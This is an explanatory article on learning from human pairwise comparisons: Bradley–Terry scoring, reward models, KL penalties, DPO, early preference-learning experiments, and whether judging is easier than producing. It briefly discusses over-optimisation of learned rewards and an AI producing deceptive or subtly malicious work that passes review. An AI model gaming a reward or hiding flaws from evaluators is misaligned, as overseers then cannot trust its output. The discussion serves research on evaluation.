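# Comparative human judgements in place of expert-written outputs: why they work as feedback for AI, and where they fail

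## What is a comparison, and how does a model learn from it?

Comparative feedback is a way to train or evaluate an AI model in which people choose the better of two outputs. The older alternative is to have people, often experts, write outputs for the model to imitate. Choosing the better output is usually easier than writing one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI named as its training method when it released ChatGPT, relies on such choices, as do the public leaderboards that rank chatbots by visitors' votes.

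A language model needs some feedback of this kind because it is first trained to predict text. It learns from web pages to continue a passage, and answering a question is only one of many ways to do that. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no further training, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a list of dates and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Developers call this further training post-training, and its materials include human-written answers and human choices.

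### One prompt handled in two ways

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) include a prompt they made up to resemble what OpenAI's customers typed. It is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career.

A careers counsellor could write the five ideas as a demonstration, which is an answer written by a person for a model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce demonstrations. For each token (a word or a piece of one), it raises the probability of the counsellor's choice given everything before it. The counsellor's wording is the only target, so if the counsellor wrote "ask for a new project" and the model gave a higher probability to "take on a new project", SFT counts the difference as an error, although most readers would accept either.

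Alternatively, the model writes two lists, A and B, and a person, called an annotator, reads both and marks A as better. That mark is a comparison. The annotator doesn't need to know how to write a good list. The dataset records the prompt, the two answers and which one the annotator preferred. Lambert points out that this feedback concerns whole responses, and that it also gives the model an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration does not. However, a single comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration may run to several hundred words.

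Annotators can supply several comparisons at once by ranking more than two answers. Ouyang and colleagues had theirs rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers yield six and nine yield 36. However, the comparisons from one ranking are not independent of each other. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass through it overfit the model they were training, so they switched to processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

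RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues practised it has three steps. The developer fine-tunes a model on demonstrations, trains a second model (the reward model) on comparisons to score answers, and then trains the first model to write answers that score well. This standard recipe adds comparisons to demonstrations rather than replacing them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

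### From votes to scores

Suppose that 100 annotators look at the two lists and 75 choose A. To turn this split into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Turned around, the gap between the two scores equals the log-odds of the choice:

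r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln[P / (1 − P)].

With 75 votes out of 100, the gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of 0, and 90 votes out of 100 give a gap of ln 9, or about 2.20.

The assumption is stronger than it looks because gaps add up. If 75 of 100 annotators also prefer a third list, C, to A, then C lies 2.20 above B, and the model predicts that 90 of 100 would choose C over B, even though nobody has compared the two. Real annotators might choose differently if they attend to warmth when comparing C with A and to practicality when comparing C with B, a pattern that one number per answer cannot represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and explicitly avoids claiming that human values really are single numbers.

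A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs one score in place of a prediction of the next token. Its training minimises

loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

over all the comparisons. On the hundred votes above, a reward model that puts no gap between A and B has an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 1.10 brings the loss down to 0.56, which is the minimum. A gap of 3 pushes it up to 0.80, worse than no gap at all, because the 25 votes for B then count as very surprising. The loss therefore rewards a gap that matches how divided the annotators are, and a larger gap only where they agree more.

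Hardly anyone collects a hundred votes on one pair of answers, though. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts two uses of the same formula, ranking chatbots and training reward models. On the chatbot leaderboard it describes, about 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is ample for estimating one score for each. In reward modelling, a typical answer appears in a single comparison, and the reward model must also score answers that no annotator has seen. It can do this only by generalising from features of the text, pooling evidence from the many pairs that resemble the career lists in some respect. The paper proves that a neural network trained this way can recover the true score gaps given enough data, if the underlying scores vary smoothly with those features.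 The error bound is looser for pairs where one answer nearly always wins, so close contests are more informative to collect.

Comparisons can recover only the gaps between scores. Adding 5 to the scores of both lists leaves every predicted vote unchanged. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally that two reward functions imply identical preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A higher score therefore doesn't show that an answer is good. If both lists consist of useless or harmful advice, 75 votes for A still produce a gap of 1.10. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another also doesn't show that the first answer is better, since annotators never compared the two.

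Comparisons don't set a zero point for a reward model's scores, so developers who want one have to choose it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. A positive score then meant that the reward model rated an answer above the average demonstration. The rejected answers also affect what a model learns. If the losing answer in every pair is obviously bad, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, the model may learn to prefer a certain format but learn little about subtle truthfulness.

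### From scores to a changed model

Once a reward model exists, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Left to itself this would go wrong fairly quickly. The reward model learned from answers of the sort that the starting model writes, and its scores for very different text are guesses. A model that searches hard for high scores will find places where the guesses are too generous, and will gain on the learned reward while losing on what the reward was meant to measure. This is over-optimisation. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. The training objective becomes: maximise

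average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model that training started from, normally the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the answers that π gives. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The number β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence.

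This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β). Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

To see what β does, suppose the starting model was equally likely to write career list A or B, and that A scores ln 3 higher. With β = 1, the trained model writes A three times as often as B, which happens to match the annotators' split. With β = 0.5, the odds are 9 to 1. With β = 0.1, they are 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, to 1, and with β = 10 they are only about 1.1 to 1. A large β keeps the model near where it began. A small β makes it almost never write B, even though a quarter of the annotators preferred B.

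The starting probability affects the result just as much. If the starting model had been a thousand times more likely to write B than A, then at β = 1 the trained model would still be 333 times more likely to write B. Comparisons reweight what a model can already do, so Lambert concludes that RLHF needs a strong starting point and cannot be the whole of post-training.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because any rescaling that preserves the order keeps the same answer on top. This holds for methods that sample several answers and keep the top one. But the formula above also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model that ranks answers correctly but inflates the gaps would push the KL-penalised model too far.

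Nobody can compute the solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Developers instead approximate it by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. In each episode of Ouyang and colleagues' set-up, the model receives a random prompt, writes one answer and gets one score, minus the KL penalty. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less so.

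DPO avoids the search by running the solution backwards. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the loser's score from the winner's, and the Bradley–Terry model uses nothing but that difference. Substituting into the reward model's loss leaves an expression in the language model's own probabilities:

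loss = −average of ln σ(β ln[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β ln[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)]).

The developer can minimise this on a fixed set of comparisons, as in ordinary supervised training. Each step raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with being much simpler to implement and more stable to train. The method still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it is also restricted to differences between scores.

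### Where the method came from

Psychologists used comparisons long before computer scientists did. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, a model for deriving measurements from pairwise choices. Researchers could use it to measure how heavy objects felt, or how extreme statements about capital punishment were, without asking anyone for a number. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the formula named after them in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked on the same model in the 1920s. Elo chess ratings use the same formula, and the gap of ln 3 from the career example is about 191 points on the Elo scale.

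Some earlier machine learning systems learned from people who rated an agent's behaviour as it acted. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes one of these, TAMER, in which a trainer watches the agent and marks single actions as positive, neutral or negative. The trainer has to judge accurately but need not be able to perform the task, and a later version of TAMER outperformed its own trainers. Other researchers had already tried pairwise choices, in small or simplified environments.

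In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017) applied learning from comparisons to the large neural networks of the day. They wanted to teach tasks for which people can recognise the desired behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. For example, no one can show a simulated robot how to move if it has many joints and a body unlike a human's. They also wanted non-experts to be able to teach these tasks without spending much time on it.

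Three processes ran at the same time. An agent acted in a simulated world and used reinforcement learning to collect as much predicted reward as it could. The system cut pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare, with new clips going out as the agent changed. The system also trained a reward model, called a reward predictor, to fit the choices made so far using the Bradley–Terry formula, where a clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. The system favoured pairs on which several copies of the reward predictor disagreed most, although in some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

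The annotators were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Their instructions told them to "select the one in which better things happen", and they could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the better clip was the one in which its centre moved further to the right, with ties decided by height. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. Each judgement took 3 to 5 seconds on average. The experiments with real people each needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time (the paper's introduction puts the lower end at 15 minutes). The feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, though Christiano and colleagues give a figure of about 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version. They estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage,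 compared with about $25 for the computing.

Annotators sometimes press the wrong key. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance of a wrong choice falls towards zero as the gap between two clips widens, so one slip on an obvious pair produces a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%. With this assumption, 75 votes out of 100 imply a slightly larger gap than under the plain formula, ln 3.5 or about 1.25, because some of the 25 dissenting votes count as noise. The correction handles slips that fall equally on both sides, but not mistakes that most annotators share.

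The test environments had a true reward, such as a game score, so the researchers could hide it from the agent and later use it to measure performance. They compared training on human choices, on the true reward, and on synthetic choices made by a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for steps that lead to success as well as for success itself. Human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels were more useful than synthetic ones because the contractors had been told to prefer clips where it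 stood upright, which helped the agent learn.

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human labels. Synthetic labels matched or nearly matched the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback failed to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On Enduro, a racing game, human feedback produced a better agent than the true reward did, because annotators gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game rewarded only the overtaking itself. The human results deserve some caution, since each curve shows a single run and the authors supplied the labels for two of the robotics tasks.

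In the best-known result, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, and that a reward function the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. DeepMind (2017) presented the backflip as something that a non-expert could teach, in some cases with as little as 30 minutes of feedback. The backflip is weaker evidence for this than it could be, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves. The paper's evidence for non-expert teaching comes from the contractors' runs on the standard tasks.

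Further tests looked at which parts of the method mattered. Fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting numerical scores on the robotics tasks, where the scale of the reward varies widely, but neither was consistently better on Atari. When all the labels came from the beginning of training, the reward predictor captured only part of the goal. A Pong agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

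Researchers began to apply the method to language models in 2019, and Lambert traces its use from there through summarisation and instruction-following to ChatGPT. In his account, RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The games had a true score that researchers could hide from the model during training and use afterwards to evaluate it. A list of career ideas has no such score, and Ouyang and colleagues measured success mainly by annotators' preferences, which they had also used for training.

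## Is judging an answer easier than writing one?

Developers who collect comparisons assume that people who could not write a good answer can still recognise one. They also tend to assume that choosing between two answers is easier than giving each a score. The first assumption can be true without the second. For example, a teacher might find marking essays far easier than writing them, yet gain nothing from reading them in pairs.

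### The case that judging is easier

Some solutions are slow to find but quick to check. A sudoku may take half an hour to fill in, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Similarly, finding the prime factors of 8,633 by dividing it by each prime in turn takes 24 attempts, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

Checking the factors of a very large number is so much easier than finding them that internet security depends on the difference, as Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. His other example is a student who solves a differential equation by an unjustified trick, then confirms the solution by substituting it into the equation. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI model can still be useful if checking its work takes much less effort than doing it.

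Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, then for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot always find one quickly.

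Outside mathematics, people often recognise quality without having the skill to produce it. A diner who cannot cook can still tell that the soup is too salty. Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, built a general argument on cases like this. His *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) proposed that AI systems should do most of the research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) while humans evaluate the results. This would save effort only if evaluating research takes less work than doing it.

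Leike draws evidence from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match even if they play badly themselves, and few people would watch if they couldn't. Buyers compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend much less time assessing work than their staff spend doing it, and if the assessments carried no information, firms that skipped them would do better.

He also cites an experiment on how often reviewing committees agree at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviews of three hours each. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, but two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees chose the best science,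 and Leike claims only that judging whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS is easier than writing one that does.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) calls the same pattern an "asymmetry of verification", but treats it as varying by task. He notes that a team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly check that it works. Other tasks are nearly symmetric, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as long as computing it. Checking can also take longer than producing the work, since fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

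Wei adds that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition maths problem, and a programmer with a good set of tests can check code without reading it. However, checking still takes work, because somebody has to write the key or the tests.

From this Wei derives what he calls verifier's law, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. Comparing two career lists ranks them fairly quickly. But annotators don't all agree on which is better, since 25 of the 100 in the earlier example preferred the other list, and the preferred list may not be the one that would help.

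### Objections and replies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the appeal to P ≠ NP relies on a biased selection of problems, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture therefore implies only that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy, which is much weaker than the claim that checking is easier in general.

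His counterexample is the property "this program eventually stops". It is trivial to write a program with this property, such as one that prints a single word and ends, but no procedure can check every program for it.

Defenders of the slogan reply that this argument compares the easiest case of writing with the hardest case of checking. The program that prints one word is as easy to check as it is to write. Anyone who receives an incomprehensible program can ask for one that obviously stops, or for a proof that it does. Similarly, a customer who orders a pile of sand at least six inches tall doesn't need to measure a borderline pile to a millionth of an inch, because they can ask for a taller one.

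Wentworth replies that sending work back helps only if the customer notices something is wrong. A writer who wants to deceive, or a system under pressure to get its work accepted, will produce work that looks obviously fine but isn't. He also argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

His critics accept that finding every flaw is hard, but think delegation doesn't require it. Auditors, for example, deter fraud by catching a reasonable share of it. A software vulnerability may also be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out. The hope is that model-written critiques can point out flaws in the same way.

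Much of this dispute is about how good the check has to be. It is usually easy to judge that a piece of work is probably decent, but often hard to judge that it contains no serious flaw. An annotator is also in a weaker position than the customer with the sand, because the annotator usually receives two answers and has to choose one, even if both are incomprehensible. The interface that Christiano and colleagues used let people answer "can't tell", which helps only partly, because it depends on annotators knowing when they can't tell.

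Leike concedes several exceptions. Writing one's signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is much easier than telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted dog picture. He also expects work designed to mislead to be harder to evaluate than honest work, and is unsure how much easier judging remains when evaluators can't test things in the real world. If an AI system has written code that might be malicious and nobody dares to run it, he thinks rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

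Ordinary expert work raises similar problems even when nobody is trying to deceive. To establish that a program is secure, a reviewer has to rule out every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one. A reader checking a long mathematical proof has to follow every step, since one error can invalidate the proof, and following a step may take the same training as writing it. A forecast that a recession has a 70% chance of starting next year is the hardest to check today, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. Judging it in advance more or less requires making another forecast.

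A different kind of objection is that some AI models seem to write better than they judge. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarisation and common-sense reasoning. The models first wrote answers, which crowd workers marked as correct or not. The models then had to pick the correct answer from a set of candidates. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but lost to them at picking. Both models did so on 7.

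The gap widened when the wrong candidates were subtle. On the XSUM summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were off topic, but did so only 19% of the time when their errors took close reading to detect. People stayed accurate in both conditions. In another test, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house they were building. When asked about the story, it said there was only one design. West and colleagues suggest that a model trained directly to reproduce expert-like text can learn to write it without the understanding a human writer would need.

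These results count against the idea that judging is easier than writing for every kind of producer, but it may still be easier for human annotators, who did well at the part that was hard for the models. The two scores also measure different things, because the judging score depends on how plausible the researchers made the wrong candidates. The paper therefore shows that the models were worse than people at judging, but not that judging was harder for them than writing. The models are also three years old, so the numbers are a poor guide to current systems.

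### Which tasks are easier to judge?

The examples so far differ mainly in what a judge needs to have in hand. The table sorts them on that basis.

| Kind of task | Is judging easier than producing? | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that anyone can apply | Yes, often by a huge margin | The check is short and mechanical | A factorisation |
| The user's own experience is the standard | Yes | The judge has direct access to what matters | A meal's flavour |
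| Someone has prepared a reference | Yes, once the reference exists | The hard part of checking is already done | A maths problem with an answer key |
| Checking repeats the work | No | There is no shorter route to the answer | The sum of two 900-digit numbers |
| Many separate factual claims | Often the reverse | Each claim needs its own search | An essay full of statistics |
| A single hidden flaw is enough to fail | Often no, especially if the author hides it | The judge has to rule out every possible flaw | Secure software |
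| The outcome lies in the future | No, until the outcome arrives | The evidence doesn't exist yet | A forecast |

A single output can fall into several rows. The diner can judge flavour well but cannot taste whether the chicken carries salmonella. Leike gives the example of nutritional supplements, whose buyers would need laboratory equipment to check whether the pills contain what the label lists. He says low-quality products often flood such markets. Wei's layperson can see that a website loads, but not whether it stores passwords safely.

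Some qualities of the career list are also easier to judge than others. A reader can tell at once whether the five ideas are clear and appealing, but it may take months to learn whether any of them restores enthusiasm for a job. The speaker in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* observes that some parts of alignment research, too, seem easier to evaluate than others. An annotator who calls an answer "better" may have judged only the parts that were easy to judge.

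### Is comparing easier than scoring?

In principle, scores contain more information than comparisons. Scoring two items out of 100 also ranks them, unless the scores are tied, so it seems that asking for the ranking alone can only lose information. A formal result to this effect in information theory, the data-processing inequality, states that processing data cannot add information to it.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this reasoning applies to people. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned to one of two versions of the same questions. One group gave a number, such as the distance between two American cities. The other saw two questions together and chose the one with the larger answer. To compare error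 rates directly, the researchers converted the numbers into rankings of consecutive items, counting a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error when people compared | Error when people scored |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
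| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

Comparing produced fewer errors on all seven tasks, and people finished sooner. Taglines and search results had no correct answer, so their figures show how often people disagreed with each other. For city distances, people's numerical estimates were barely better than random guessing, which would give an error of 50%. Shah and colleagues infer that people don't compare two things by mentally scoring each one and then subtracting. If they did, the two columns would be about equal.

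Lower error per answer doesn't settle the matter, because each comparison also carries less information. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each method could recover the true values of d items from n answers. In their model, a person's score equals the true value plus random noise with variance σ_c². With n/d scores for each item, the average squared error per item is

dσ_c²/n,

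which is the noise variance divided by the number of scores. For comparisons they used Thurstone's model, in which a person perceives the difference between two items with noise of variance σ_o² and reports only which seems larger. Even with the best possible method of estimation, the worst-case error then lies between

0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n.

The quantity κ depends on how widely the true values can spread relative to the noise, and it cannot exceed 1/4. All three expressions contain the same factor d/n, so collecting more answers doesn't change the choice between comparing and scoring. That choice depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is and how far apart the items are. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later paper by Shah and others, reaches the same conclusion.

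The formula is of little use as a practical threshold because its two limits are so far apart. It guarantees that comparing is better only if σ_o² is below one eightieth of σ_c², and that scoring is better only if σ_o² is at least 5,000 times σ_c². Real tasks probably fall somewhere in between. Shah and colleagues give more useful advice, which is to try both methods on a few items whose true values are known and see which has less noise.

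They then ran three tasks of their own, repeatedly drawing five people from each version and estimating the true values from their answers. For city distances, comparisons cut the squared error from 0.330 to 0.168, on a scale where the values ran from −1 to 1. For piano notes, they cut it from 0.508 to 0.444. For spelling mistakes, where the two methods had similar noise, scoring had a lower error than comparisons (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was tiny compared with the variation between draws. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better on all three tasks.

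The pairs also have to be well chosen. Suppose the items are split into two halves, and all but one of the pairs compare items within the same half. The position of one half relative to the other then depends on that one pair. Shah and colleagues show that their limit on the error grows with the cube of the number of items in this case, compared with the square when the pairs are well spread. Scores don't have this problem because they all refer to the same scale.

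### Best–worst choices

Annotators can also choose the best and worst from a small group. With four items, these two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared this method with rating scales by asking people how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In the rating version, 20 people placed each term on a scale from −4 to 4. In the other version, people saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Both versions used the same total number of responses, about 64,000.

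Nobody knows exactly how positive "fairly good" is, so the researchers could not check the results against true values. Instead, they measured split-half reliability. They divided the responses at random into two halves, calculated scores from each half, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. Best–worst choices reached .98 and ratings .95. Best–worst choices needed only 30% as many responses to reach .95.

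The advantage was larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where reliability was .79 with best–worst choices and only .17 with ratings. When the same person rated the same term twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, the ratings differed in 37% of cases. Kiritchenko and Mohammad report this repeat test only for the rating scale, so it doesn't show that people are more consistent when they choose. The experiment also didn't equalise effort, since one best–worst response requires reading four terms and making two choices.

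### Comparisons in school examinations

Examiners have tried comparisons on much longer texts. They read two essays and pick the better one, a method education researchers call comparative judgement. The Bradley–Terry model then turns many such choices into a score for each essay. Exam boards have a reason to be interested. Walland and Benton (2026) explain in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* that detailed mark schemes take so long to apply that usually only one marker reads each essay. The student's result then depends partly on how strict that marker is.

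In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) asked why comparative judgement works. They used 150 essays from an English GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. Sixteen experienced examiners had compared randomly chosen pairs of essays, and 18 others had compared pairs that software selected during the judging. Another 17 markers had each given all 150 essays an ordinary mark. Benton and Gallacher assessed each set of scores by how well it predicted the same pupils' results in other English assessments.

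Comparisons predicted those results better than a single marker's raw marks did. However, adjusting the marks for each marker's severity and spread removed all of the advantage of the software-selected comparisons and almost half the advantage of the random ones. Benton and Gallacher then built artificial comparisons from the ordinary marks. For each pair of essays that an examiner had compared, they took the marks that one marker had given to both and treated the essay with the higher mark as the winner. These artificial comparisons predicted about as well as the real ones. Benton and Gallacher concluded that the method gains from collecting many judgements per essay and combining them statistically, and that examiners don't judge better when they see essays side by side.

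This seems to conflict with the Mechanical Turk experiments, in which people who compared made fewer errors than people who scored. A plausible explanation is that the 17 markers had a mark scheme, so although they had never marked this paper before, their marks may already have contained most of what a comparison would reveal. Most people have no such scale for the pitch of a piano note. Paid annotators who judge chatbot answers probably fall between the two, depending on how detailed their instructions are.

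The study also shows that a reliability figure can mislead. The figure, scale separation reliability, estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences rather than error. It was .97 for the software-selected comparisons and .72 for the random ones, yet the random ones predicted other results better. Benton and Gallacher take this as confirmation that selecting pairs adaptively inflates the statistic. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets and found the statistic an acceptable proxy for agreement between judges, but they advise researchers to require .8 instead of the customary .7. They also found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

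Even ten comparisons are too many for some purposes. AQA's *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?* rejects switching an exam with over a million scripts to comparisons because of the extra work for examiners, although a single comparison is quicker than marking an essay. Marks are also better when people need an explanation. According to *Judges’ views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022), a main disadvantage of comparisons is that they give teachers less detail about a pupil's performance and make it less clear how examiners reached their decisions. A mark scheme can show that a pupil lost marks for punctuation. Marks also suit decisions about a fixed standard, such as a pass, because comparisons alone show only which essay is better.

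### Pairs that are nearly equal

Comparisons are easier when the two items differ more. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports figures from an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarise text. Researchers on that project agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and about 65% of the hardest, where chance agreement would be 50%. When annotators discussed a comparison, agreement rose to 95%, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from details that one of them had missed.

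Gooding and colleagues had six trained annotators choose the best of five summaries. Agreement averaged a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.46 with a new interface that asked annotators to rank as many of the top summaries as they wished, though they were also less used to this interface. Agreement was also related to how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting, so such hesitation may help identify difficult cases.

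The close contests that Sun and colleagues found more informative are often the pairs that annotators find hardest, which is a problem for anyone collecting comparisons to train a reward model. To address this, the workshop paper *Comparing Comparisons* proposes showing people two pairs, asking which is easier to compare, and collecting a preference only for that pair. Their choice of the easier pair gives information about how strong their preference is, which an ordinary comparison does not.

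### Why a comparison need not be a check

None of these results show that a person who ranks two answers knows whether either is true. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A says yes and clearly explains how the body processes each one. Answer B says no in a single blunt sentence. An annotator with no medical training could easily pick A as the more helpful answer in a few seconds. The annotator would have to look up the two medicines or ask a pharmacist to find out which answer is right.

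If annotators always prefer the better-explained answer, and the quality of an explanation is unrelated to whether the answer is true, they will pick the true answer only half the time when exactly one of the two is true. They will still agree with each other every time, so the split-half reliability of their choices will be perfect. High reliability was reasonable evidence of quality for Kiritchenko and Mohammad because how positive a phrase sounds depends on how speakers hear it, but whether two medicines interact doesn't depend on what annotators think.

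Instructions can widen the gap between ranking and checking. Walland and Benton told their examiners that gut reaction was fine and that they should not re-mark the essays. This is sensible advice for experienced examiners judging prose, who take in most of what matters as they read, but it would be poor advice for someone judging a legal argument or a medical claim.

In the Chartered College of Teaching's *Compare the marking*, teachers who used comparisons at a secondary school struggled with analytical essays on *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, which required them to weigh coherence and truth at the same time. They suspected that quick, accurate comparisons are much easier to make when judging writing quality.

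Comparisons can be accurate if annotators know something about the subject. People who compared distances between American cities were right 83% of the time, which Shah and colleagues could check because the distances were on record.

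## Can comparisons train a model to outdo the people who write examples?

A model that only imitates people should write about as well as they do. Comparisons leave more room for improvement, because an annotator can pick out an answer that is better than anything they would have written. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 and 2021 that annotators preferred some of their models' summaries and long answers to human-written ones, and Meta's researchers made a broader claim in 2023. These models are now several generations old, so the results are not a guide to current systems, but they are still useful because the researchers tested some of the models directly against human writers.

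### Why imitation has a ceiling

Suppose a developer collects answers to the career question from many counsellors. SFT minimises the average of −ln π(answer | prompt), and the model that does this best gives each answer the same probability as the counsellors do. If one counsellor in ten gives bad advice, a model that imitates them perfectly also gives bad advice one time in ten. Annotators comparing its answers with new ones from the same counsellors would have no reason to favour either set, so its win rate would be 50%.

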